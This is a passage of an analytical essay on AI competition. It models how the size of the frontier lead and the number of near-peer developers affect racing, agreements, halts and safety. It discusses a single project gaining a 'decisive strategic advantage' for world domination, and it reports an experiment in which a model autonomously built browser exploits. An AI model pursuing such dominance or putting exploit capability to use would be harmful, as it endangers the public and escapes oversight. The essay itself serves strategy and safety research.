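# The number of AI developers close behind the leader, and why it matters apart from the size of the lead

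## Two different quantities: the leader's lead and the number of developers behind it

In the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the *lead* is the time by which the front-running organisation is ahead of its nearest rival. The number of rivals close behind it is a separate quantity. Writers on AI strategy have mostly asked about the lead, since a lead lets the front-runner be more cautious, and a very large one might let it dominate everybody else. The number of close rivals affects how many parties a bargain needs, how many must hold back for a slowdown to matter, and how many could combine against the leader.

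### Lead, lag and near-peers

A *developer* is an organisation that trains its own most advanced AI models, whether a company such as OpenAI or a state project. Its *lag* is the number of months it would need to reach the leader's present capability. The lead is the runner-up's lag, the shortest in the field. A developer with a lag of three months will reach the leader's present capability in three months, but by then the leader will usually have improved.

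A *near-peer* is a developer whose lag is shorter than a stated window, and the *near-peer count* is the number of such developers. The right window depends on the question. Four months might suit someone asking which developers could match a new model before its successor comes out, while finding out who would catch up during a year's pause needs a window of twelve. The count excludes the leader, so "three capable developers" means a leader and two near-peers.

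Now take five developers, a leader and four behind it, in four situations. The lags are invented.

| | One developer close behind the runner-up | Three developers close behind the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| **Short lead (1 month)** | Lags of 1, 2, 14 and 16 months. Near-peer count: 2 with a four-month window, 2 with a twelve-month window | Lags of 1, 2, 2 and 3 months. Near-peer count: 4 with a four-month window, 4 with a twelve-month window |
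| **Long lead (9 months)** | Lags of 9, 10, 22 and 24 months. Near-peer count: 0 with a four-month window, 2 with a twelve-month window | Lags of 9, 10, 10 and 11 months. Near-peer count: 0 with a four-month window, 4 with a twelve-month window |

Anyone who knows only that the lead is one month cannot tell the two upper cells apart. There is at least one near-peer if the lead is shorter than the window and none if it is longer, but the lead gives no other information about the count.

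In the lower row, both leaders are nine months ahead, so neither has a near-peer within a four-month window. The difference appears only if the leader stops while the others keep their pace. On the left, two developers have caught up by the tenth month, and the next arrives a year later. On the right, all four have caught up by the eleventh month.

Months are also an imperfect measure of advantage. If capability can be measured on a scale where doubling is meaningful, and it doubles every six months, a developer three months behind has about 70 per cent of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, that developer has only an eighth. A short lead can therefore be a large advantage when progress is fast enough, and much of the early writing on the subject assumed progress would be that fast.

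### Why the lead came to stand for both

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the terms of the discussion in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability. In its fifth chapter, he considers whether a single project could come to dictate the future. According to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the chapter for a reading group, a project would do so by gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. A project gains this advantage if its capability is far enough ahead of other projects'. A faster takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it) widens the gap, which also depends on how quickly ideas spread and how easily a leader can stay ahead. Bostrom's historical cases show leads of a few months to a few years.

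The argument so far depends on the size of the leader's lead and leaves out the number of projects because of an assumption about the speed of takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson pointed this out when he reviewed the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Bostrom thought takeoff was more likely to last somewhere between minutes and years than decades or centuries. He accepted that there might be more than one project, but on Hanson's reading he expected only the first to matter, because the delays between projects would resemble those between countries that built nuclear weapons or rockets. If takeoff lasts a week, it makes no difference whether one developer or nineteen are a year behind. If it lasts three years, all of them are still in the field for most of it. Bostrom had a partial answer even then. If progress accelerates, a project that starts just after the leader may still be far inferior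 when the leader reaches superintelligence, which extends the doubling example above.

Hanson did not believe the premise, which required a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources to innovate faster than everyone else combined. He could find no plausible way for it to do so. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's summary, argued that new technologies usually spread, by sale or lease, and that even in war coalitions share them until at most a handful of factions remain. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The required gain shrinks as the budget grows, so the figure applies only to budgets of about that size. It also depends on the rivals' combined size rather than their number, since three large rivals and twenty small ones could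 have the same total resources. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) disputes an argument that does depend on number, which holds that there will always be other projects only slightly behind the front-runner and that they will form coalitions to counterbalance it.

Much strategic writing pictures only two rivals, usually the United States and China, and this habit also had the same effect as the assumption about speed. With two rivals, the number behind the leader is always one, so only the lead can vary. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, warned that the greatest risks come in a tight race and that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two players who choose between racing and a moratorium. Its only measure of distance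 is the front-runner's capability advantage, which the model combines with a measure of technological uncertainty. As that uncertainty falls towards zero, even the smallest advantage becomes a sure win. The model doesn't include a third developer, so it can't show what one would do.

Bostrom discussed competitors in the plural in the book's fourteenth chapter, on collaboration. *Superintelligence 28*, a later instalment of the reading group, summarizes his argument that if several projects are close to success and the first will reap large benefits, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom called this a race dynamic, and he expected collaboration to bring more safety and slower progress. A note in the same instalment adds that competitors would not usually abandon all precautions, because a winner who has done so may take over a world that is worth nothing.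 In the instalment's dissent, the policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that safety and capability trade off as neatly as such a model requires, since customers may reward careful firms.

The 2014 book discusses the size of the lead and the number of competitors in separate chapters. A year earlier, Bostrom had co-written *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which includes both in one *race model*, a mathematical model in which competitors trade safety against speed to finish first. It uses separate symbols for the number of teams and the gap between the top two. The distinction also matters in practice. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging the Western developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. A merger would cut the number of Western competitors and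 so probably reduce racing among them. For racing between the United States and China, however, Forethought names the size of the American lead as the main thing to influence. A merger might lengthen that lead by pooling computing power or shorten it by prompting China to speed up.

### Choices that depend on other developers' choices

Whether a developer cuts corners depends on what it expects the others to do. In game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each participant, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Suppose two developers each test a new model for eight weeks before release, and each would gain customers by releasing a week before the other. One cuts testing to seven weeks, the other to six, and so on. They stop when both test for one week, because customers would refuse a product tested for less. This is a Nash equilibrium because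 neither developer gains by changing its testing time alone, although both were better off at eight weeks.

The *prisoner's dilemma* and the *assurance game* (also called the stag hunt) look alike from outside but have different equilibria. The numbers below are made-up scores for one developer, and higher is better.

| What the two developers do | Score in a prisoner's dilemma | Score in an assurance game |
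|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races, the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back, the other races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, when both could have had 3. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes competition over safety in this way, with every company investing less in safety than it would like while their relative positions stay much the same.

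The assurance game swaps the top two scores. A developer now does best when it and its rival both hold back, perhaps because it believes a race could end in a disaster that would harm it too. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. In the hunting story, a group can bring down a stag only if every hunter stays at his post, but any hunter can catch a hare alone. A hunter who suspects that someone will leave goes after a hare himself.

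The number of developers affects the two games differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is already the better choice against one rival, so adding rivals gives a developer no new reason to race. In the assurance game, each additional developer is one more that might race. Suppose that holding back scores 4 if all the others hold back and 1 otherwise, while racing scores 3 if all the others hold back and 2 otherwise. If *p* is the chance that all the others hold back, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If each of the others decides independently, a developer among three needs to be at least 71 per cent confident that each of the others will hold back. The figure rises to 84 per cent among five developers and 96 per cent among twenty.

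A leader far enough ahead to stop for a while and still be in front loses little by holding back alone, so a long lead raises its score for that outcome. If the score is 1.8 instead of 1, the leader needs only a one-in-six chance that all the others hold back. The confidence it needs in each of them falls to 41 per cent among three developers and 64 per cent among five, but it is still 91 per cent among twenty. In this toy case, a long lead helps a great deal when there are few developers but rather little when there are many. Real developers watch one another, and if their choices tend to match, the chance that all hold back is higher than independence implies, so the figures for twenty are probably too pessimistic.

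### The weakest, the best and the sum

The hunters fail if one of them leaves, but other joint efforts succeed if one person succeeds. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) gave this difference its standard form. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good, a benefit such as flood defence that everyone in a community shares, is the sum of the members' contributions. The paper added two rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, so any one member can limit the total. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction writes this as *X* = min *x*ᵢ, where *X* is what the community gets and *x*ᵢ is what member *i* contributes. A dike around an island works like this, because the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, the community gets the largest single contribution.

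Suppose three developers put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into safety. The sum is 16, the minimum 2 and the maximum 9. If two more developers join with efforts of 1 and 4, the sum rises to 21, the minimum falls to 1, and the maximum stays at 9. In general, a newcomer that contributes any effort raises the sum, cannot raise the minimum, and cannot lower the maximum. Whether a larger field is good or bad therefore depends on which of the three determines overall safety, and none of them depends on the size of the lead.

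AI has examples of each. Published safety research is roughly a sum, because developers can build on one another's findings. A test that reliably detects hidden faults in a model is closer to a best shot, because once one developer has invented and published it, all can use it. A worldwide slowdown is a *weakest-link outcome*, one that the least cautious or least willing participant determines for everybody. An *any-one outcome* happens if a single participant brings it about, and it can be helpful, like the test, or harmful, like the release of a dangerous model that nobody can then recall. The breakdown of a slowdown is also an any-one outcome, because any participant can end the slowdown by abandoning it.

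The rule also changes how people behave. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the prediction that free riding, or sharing the benefit while leaving others to contribute, should be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule. Their experiments, in which participants moved in turn, strongly confirmed it. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can make up for a missing stretch of dike, so anyone who shirks is harmed too. Under the best-shot rule, a second contribution adds nothing once somebody has made a larger one. Developers may still break a slowdown that depends on every one of them, because their incentives differ from the islanders'. An islander who neglects the dike is flooded along with the others, but a developer that races while the rest hold back may win the market, or more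 than that, before any harm reaches it.

The number of capable developers matters for three questions. Can developers reach and keep an *agreement*, a commitment by several developers or states to limit how they develop AI? Can they carry out a *halt*, a stop or deliberate slowdown in raising the capability of the most advanced models, when there may be an *outsider*, a capable developer that has not joined? And can one developer or coalition carry out a *decisive act*, which ends the competition by leaving no rival able to build comparable AI? Each question is considered for three, five and twenty capable developers, including the leader.

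## Counting the developers close behind the leader

A researcher can measure how many developers are close behind the leader by counting those within a time window, weighting developers by size, or counting the parties that decide for themselves. These methods can give answers that differ several-fold for the same field.

### Developers inside a time window

Counting near-peers requires knowing each developer's lag. Nobody can observe a lag directly, because it depends on the follower's future progress, so analysts estimate it from past results. They take a developer's best test score today and find when a rival's model first reached it. If that was three months ago, the developer is about three months behind. The estimate is right if the developer improves as fast as the front of the field did over those three months, and too low if it improves more slowly.

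*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this method on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind, because a measured lag grows by a day every day and drops only at the next release. If a developer releases a model every four months and is two months behind each time, its measured lag runs from two months to six, so it is inside a four-month window only half the time.

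### The numbers-equivalent

A window count gives a giant and a start-up the same weight. Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares. One divided by the index is the *numbers-equivalent*, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. With *n* equal firms, each share is 1/*n*, so the index is *n* × 1/*n*² = 1/*n* and the numbers-equivalent is *n*. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, credits this interpretation to the economist Morris Adelman. Regulators usually write shares as percentages, so the index runs up to 10,000 and 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms.

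Here are five developers with invented shares of the computing power used for AI, usually called compute.

| Developer | Share of compute | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.1600 |
| B | 30% | 0.0900 |
| C | 15% | 0.0225 |
| D | 10% | 0.0100 |
| E | 5% | 0.0025 |
| **Sum** | **100%** | **0.2850** |

The numbers-equivalent is one divided by 0.285, or 3.5, so these five developers are as concentrated as three and a half equal ones. If sixteen small developers replaced E and divided its 5 per cent equally, the field would have twenty developers, but the numbers-equivalent would still be 3.5.

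This method suits questions about resources, such as whether the followers together could outspend the leader. It is a poor guide to outcomes that a single developer could cause, since any of the sixteen small developers could release a dangerous model if it managed to build one. It also doesn't measure time, so Developer B might be a month or two years behind the leader.

Results from real data depend heavily on what the shares measure. Akimitsu puts the index for usage of the most advanced models near 1,150, equivalent to almost nine equal providers. Usage is only loosely related to capability, because a cheap model can attract a lot of it. Shares of compute by country give a much smaller number. About 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter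 of the research institute Epoch AI. The numbers-equivalent for countries is therefore between 1.8 and 1.9, regardless of how the other 18 per cent is divided.

### Parties that decide for themselves

An agreement needs the consent of whoever controls each developer, and one party may control several, so a list of company names can count the same party twice. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of 36 providers of large models, with separate entries for Google AI and DeepMind, which belong to the same company. The paper also maps investments, partnerships and supplies of compute between organisations. These ties can give one company influence over another without making the two a single decision-maker.

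Developers backed by the same government are harder to count. China supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through a state fund of about $8 billion and by other means, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. This support doesn't amount to command, and the four companies compete with one another. But a government that funds them could probably order all four to stop or to work together. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a Forethought paper, considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not.

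A supplier may also influence how many developers stay close behind the leader. By Akimitsu's figures, one firm does close to 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that current AI chips require. It trains no models, so counts of developers leave it out, but many developers would struggle without it.

### The field in late 2026

Anthropic led in early December 2026. Its Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale. Bogaart and colleagues give the previous record as 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 also ranked first, with a score of 65, on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on that index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

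OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra later in November. It and Fable 5.2 are the two models at the top of the ECI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Google's position depends on the index. It led on Artificial Analysis until 9 November, so by 3 December its lag there was under a month. *The Epoch Brief* for 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied on the ECI with Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 52 days old.

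The newest lags for Moonshot and Amazon are Raschka's, measured on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. The lags for the other five come from applying the same backward look to ECI scores that Epoch AI published for models released up to mid-June 2026. The reference date is 16 June, so these figures are nearly six months old.

| Developer | Model | Approximate lag (months) | Date | Source |
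|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Leader | 9 November | Bogaart and colleagues |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 to 1 | Late November | Hong |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | 1 to 2 | October and November | PYMNTS; Mantell and Stewart |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 3 December | Raschka |
| Amazon | Ergo | 6 | 3 December | Raschka |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 6 | 16 June | Epoch AI |
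| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 7 | 16 June | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 7 | 16 June | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 16 June | Epoch AI |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 10 | 16 June | Epoch AI |

The leader has two near-peers within two months, three within four months and seven within eight months. Counting the leader, that makes three, four or eight capable developers, depending on the cutoff. The eight-month count is probably a minimum, since the table leaves out ByteDance and Tencent, which 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* lists among the large companies building China's AI.

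The count can also change quickly. On the June scores alone, when OpenAI led, it had one near-peer within two months, still one within four and six within eight. Google was then just over four months behind and Moonshot seven. Both are now within four months, although some of Moonshot's change may come from the switch of index. Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and xAI may have gained or lost as much ground since June.

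The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a score of 152.7, with an interval from 149.0 to 159.7. Z.ai would have been less than two months behind in June at the top of that interval, and more than ten months behind at the bottom. The interval probably overstates the uncertainty about how far behind Z.ai was, because some of the error is common to all the models. Epoch now also calculates the chance that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 99 per cent chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, although Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts the two only two points apart. Astra has a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so it remains uncertain which of those two is ahead.

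Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis only at maximum effort. One effort setting lower, the leading models tie at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* puts Gemini 4 Neon third, at 61. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close enough that a change of setting can erase the lead, but no setting would bring DeepSeek's June model level with them.

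### How often the lead changes

Epoch's record of past leaders also indicates how crowded the front is. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and topped the ECI for about a year. OpenAI's o1 held the second-longest lead, a little over three months. In the data up to June 2026, the lead had changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model had stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. GPT-6 Astra led for about nine weeks, from early September until Fable 5.2 arrived, and was level with Opus 5.5 for part of that time.

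These figures describe models, and a developer can overtake its own model. By the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI models set five new records and a Google model set one between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and June 2026. A single developer that released a better model every seven weeks, with no rival less than a year behind, would produce the same median tenure. The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of how many developers are close behind the leader.

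### Open-weight and Chinese developers

Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models, so the gap between open and closed models is partly a gap between countries. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, between January and May 2026. Epoch's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months. Raschka's newer figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the gap has not grown since, though it uses a different index. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, about three months further back than the best Chinese one.

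Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Moonshot's three-month lag would be a new low, but the two figures come from different indexes, and Epoch's own figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro might differ.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in an essay on 30 November 2026 that American laboratories at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". After the Chinese company DeepSeek's releases in early 2025, he had told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that three to five American companies and one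 Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier.

The low end of Amodei's range for China is twice Raschka's figure for Moonshot. Unreleased models could explain much of that difference, because Amodei can see his own company's and outsiders cannot. He also wants Congress to limit the speed of AI development, and such a limit is easier to defend if China is far behind.

### What public scores miss

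Public scores measure only the models a developer has released. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models private for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly, according to a 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk. The analysis adds two months to the American lead for this reason. That figure is a personal estimate, but it is plausible that the lead is larger than public scores suggest. If so, followers look closer than they are, which inflates the near-peer count. The effect may grow, because Anthropic has put the general release of new frontier models on hold, as Freedom Bunker also reported. Its public score will stay the same even if its private models improve, so its rivals will appear to catch up. A follower with a strong unreleased model would instead make the count too low.

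*Distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes followers look more independent than they are. ChinaTalk cites Anthropic's disclosure in February 2026 that Chinese developers had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, 13 million of them by MiniMax. A campaign by Alibaba, reported in September, involved 151 million. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, starts from the top American laboratories having roughly 16 times more compute than the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about half. ChinaTalk's author acknowledges that evidence for this estimate is scarce, but thinks the benefit of following closely is somewhat larger, because followers can also buy older training data cheaply and copy proven methods.

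Whether distillation inflates the count depends on what is being counted. A distilled model can do whatever its tests show, so its developer belongs in a count of those who could release a dangerous model now. But that developer may be unable to take the lead, or to keep up its pace without distilling others' models, so a count of potential leaders should leave it out. Distillation may also be becoming less useful to followers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

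Applying these corrections to the table of developers greatly changes the near-peer count. The third row below adds seven months to each Chinese developer's lag, roughly ChinaTalk's estimate of how much further behind China would be if it could not follow the United States.

| Near-peers of the leader, late 2026 | Within 2 months | Within 4 months | Within 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public scores | 2 | 3 | 7 |
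| Two months added to Chinese lags, for unreleased American models | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Seven months added to Chinese lags, for the loss of American models to learn from | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All Chinese developers as one decision-maker | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Each country as one decision-maker | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first column hardly changes until the last row, because OpenAI and Google are the only developers in it. The eight-month column changes the most. Four developers have lags of six or seven months, and two of them are Chinese. A count based on an eight-month window therefore relies on the weakest figures.

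Public scores also leave out compute, which can make the count too high or too low. A Chinese developer whose model scores well may have too few chips to run it for many users or to test many new ideas at once, so its score overstates its position. Parrack estimates the American advantage at about nine to one for AI compute, while ChinaTalk estimates 16 to one for the leading laboratories. Other developers have plenty of compute but poor scores. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, which it labels speculative, is about fifty times its estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In June 2026, both companies were about ten months behind the leader, so a count by public scores treats them alike. But xAI probably had the better chance of closing the gap with a single large training run, so leaving it out may make the count too low.

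An overall score also hides strengths and weaknesses in particular fields. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, with a record 170 on Epoch's index, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167, as Lee reported. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked first overall on the paper's test of economically valuable work but was weak at software engineering.

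In computer security, followers are further behind than their general scores suggest. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch's index for cyber capability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A four-month window based on cyber capability would have contained no open-weight developer, so general scores inflate the count in this field.

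A model six months behind the leader may still be capable enough to do damage. Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches their users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 this task in an isolated test environment. Without human input, the model built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. GLM-5.3's weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The people and groups able to attempt such an attack therefore far outnumber the developers.

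## When the gap matters and when the number matters: a simple race model

A leader may cut corners because one rival is close behind or because many are. The race model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013, and again in *AI & Society* in 2016, can separate these two explanations and is simple enough to solve by hand.

### How the race works

Each of *n* teams independently receives a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s*; otherwise it causes a disaster.

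A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so one unit of capability is the progress a team gives up by taking full precautions. If full precautions delay a developer by twelve months, a one-month lead is a gap of 1/12, and μ = 1 means that the strongest possible team is a year ahead of the weakest possible one. The larger μ is, the harder it is for a weak team to catch up by taking risks.

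Each team's choice depends on what it knows about the teams' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium when no team knows any capability, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows them all. The examples below use μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, so each team regards a rival's success as half as bad as a disaster.

### When nobody knows any capability

Teams that know nothing are in the same position, so in equilibrium they all choose the same *s*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

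The team's chance of winning rises. Wherever the best rival stands, the chance that the team's own draw falls below it by less than ε is ε/μ. In those cases the team now wins a race it would have lost, and gets *s* instead of (1 − *e*)*s*, a gain of *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.

Its AI also becomes more dangerous. This matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = μ/(*ne*), capped at 1. Bigger changes in safety don't benefit the team either, and the result matches the published formula.

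The gap between the top two doesn't appear in the formula, because nobody can see it. The number of teams does, because it affects how much a team expects to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. A team among twenty expects to win only one time in twenty, so it has little reason to care how dangerous its AI would be, but cutting corners improves its chance of winning by the same amount as in a race between two. With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams take full precautions, three choose a safety level of 0.67, five choose 0.4 and twenty choose 0.1. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 0 to 33, 60 and 90 per cent.

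### When everyone knows every capability

Now suppose that all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing safety below *s* − Δ. Overtaking would be worth just under *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently if *s* > Δ/*e*. The highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller.

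*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula for two states as the limiting case of a more general model. It also gives the runner-up's safety level, which is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. The two then have equal scores, so the leader would lose if it took any more precautions.

The number of teams does not affect the leader's choice, because a team in third place would have to give up even more safety than the runner-up to win, and so is less tempted to try. A leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent whether it has one rival or nineteen. If full precautions take twelve months, a leader needs to be six months ahead to take them all. With a lead of one month, it chooses a safety level of about 0.17.

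The number can still matter by changing the gap. With *n* uniform draws, the probability density of a gap Δ is *n*(μ − Δ)ⁿ⁻¹/μⁿ. Averaging the risk 1 − Δ/*e* over all gaps smaller than *e* gives an overall disaster risk of

1 − [μ/(*e*(*n* + 1))] × [1 − (1 − *e*/μ)ⁿ⁺¹]

as long as μ is at least *e*. This is the published formula in a different arrangement. For three teams it comes to 1 − 2 × 0.9375/4, or 53 per cent.

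### When each team knows only its own

A team that knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals' doesn't know the gap, though a strong team can guess that it is probably ahead. If stronger teams end up with higher scores, the strongest always wins, and a team with capability *x* wins with probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. The same balance of gain against loss then gives *se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is *s* = *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk.

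Extra teams now have two opposite effects on the risk of disaster. Each team is less careful at any given capability, but the winner is more likely to be a strong team. The table shows the risk in all three situations for μ = 1 and for μ = 6, where cutting corners makes up for a much smaller gap in capability.

| Teams | Nobody knows, μ = 1 | Each knows its own, μ = 1 | Everyone knows all, μ = 1 | Nobody knows, μ = 6 | Each knows its own, μ = 6 | Everyone knows all, μ = 6 |
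|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 0% | 0.9% | 12% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |
| 20 | 90% | 91% | 90% | 40% | 46% | 52% |

Armstrong and colleagues noticed that five teams can be safer than two when each knows only its own capability, as in the column for μ = 6. This doesn't extend to large fields: with twenty teams, the risk in that column is 46 per cent. At μ = 1, information makes a large difference with two teams and almost none with twenty.

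### Whether more teams shrink the lead

When capabilities are public, extra teams raise the risk only by bringing the top two closer together. With *n* teams, uniform draws cut the interval from 0 to μ into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length. The gap between the top two is one of these pieces, so its average is μ/(*n* + 1). If μ is a year, the average lead is four months with two teams, three months with three, two months with five and about 17 days with twenty.

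The gap shrinks as teams join because none can exceed the ceiling at μ, so newcomers crowd in just below it. If capabilities instead follow an exponential distribution, which has no ceiling, the leader exceeds the runner-up by the same average distance whatever level the runner-up has reached. Extra teams then raise both equally on average, and the average gap never changes. The normal distribution, or bell curve, lies in between. Here is the average gap for each distribution, as a percentage of the average gap when there are only two teams.

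| Teams | Uniform | Normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 100% |
| 20 | 14% | 41% | 100% |

With exponential draws, the number of teams no longer affects the risk when capabilities are public. If the average gap is one third and enmity is 0.5, the disaster risk is 48 per cent for two, three, five or twenty teams. More surprisingly, the number of teams also has no effect when nobody knows any capability. Cutting safety by ε then raises a team's chance of winning by ε/(*nm*), where *m* is the average capability. This gain shrinks with *n* as fast as the loss from the added risk does, so the equilibrium safety is *m*/*e* for any number of teams. In both situations, the effect of extra teams depends on how quickly very high capabilities become rare. Normal draws also have no upper limit, but very high capabilities become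 rare faster than with exponential draws, so the risk still rises with the number of teams, though less steeply than with uniform draws.

The ten developers in the late-2026 table fit uniform draws better than exponential ones. They are spread over about ten months, and the leader is at most one month ahead. With that spread, the average lead would be about 1.1 months for ten uniform draws and about 3.5 months for ten exponential draws. But exponential draws would still produce a lead of a month or less about a quarter of the time. The comparison is also limited because some of the lags are months old and the table includes only developers good enough to be worth listing.

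### Developers that learn from one another

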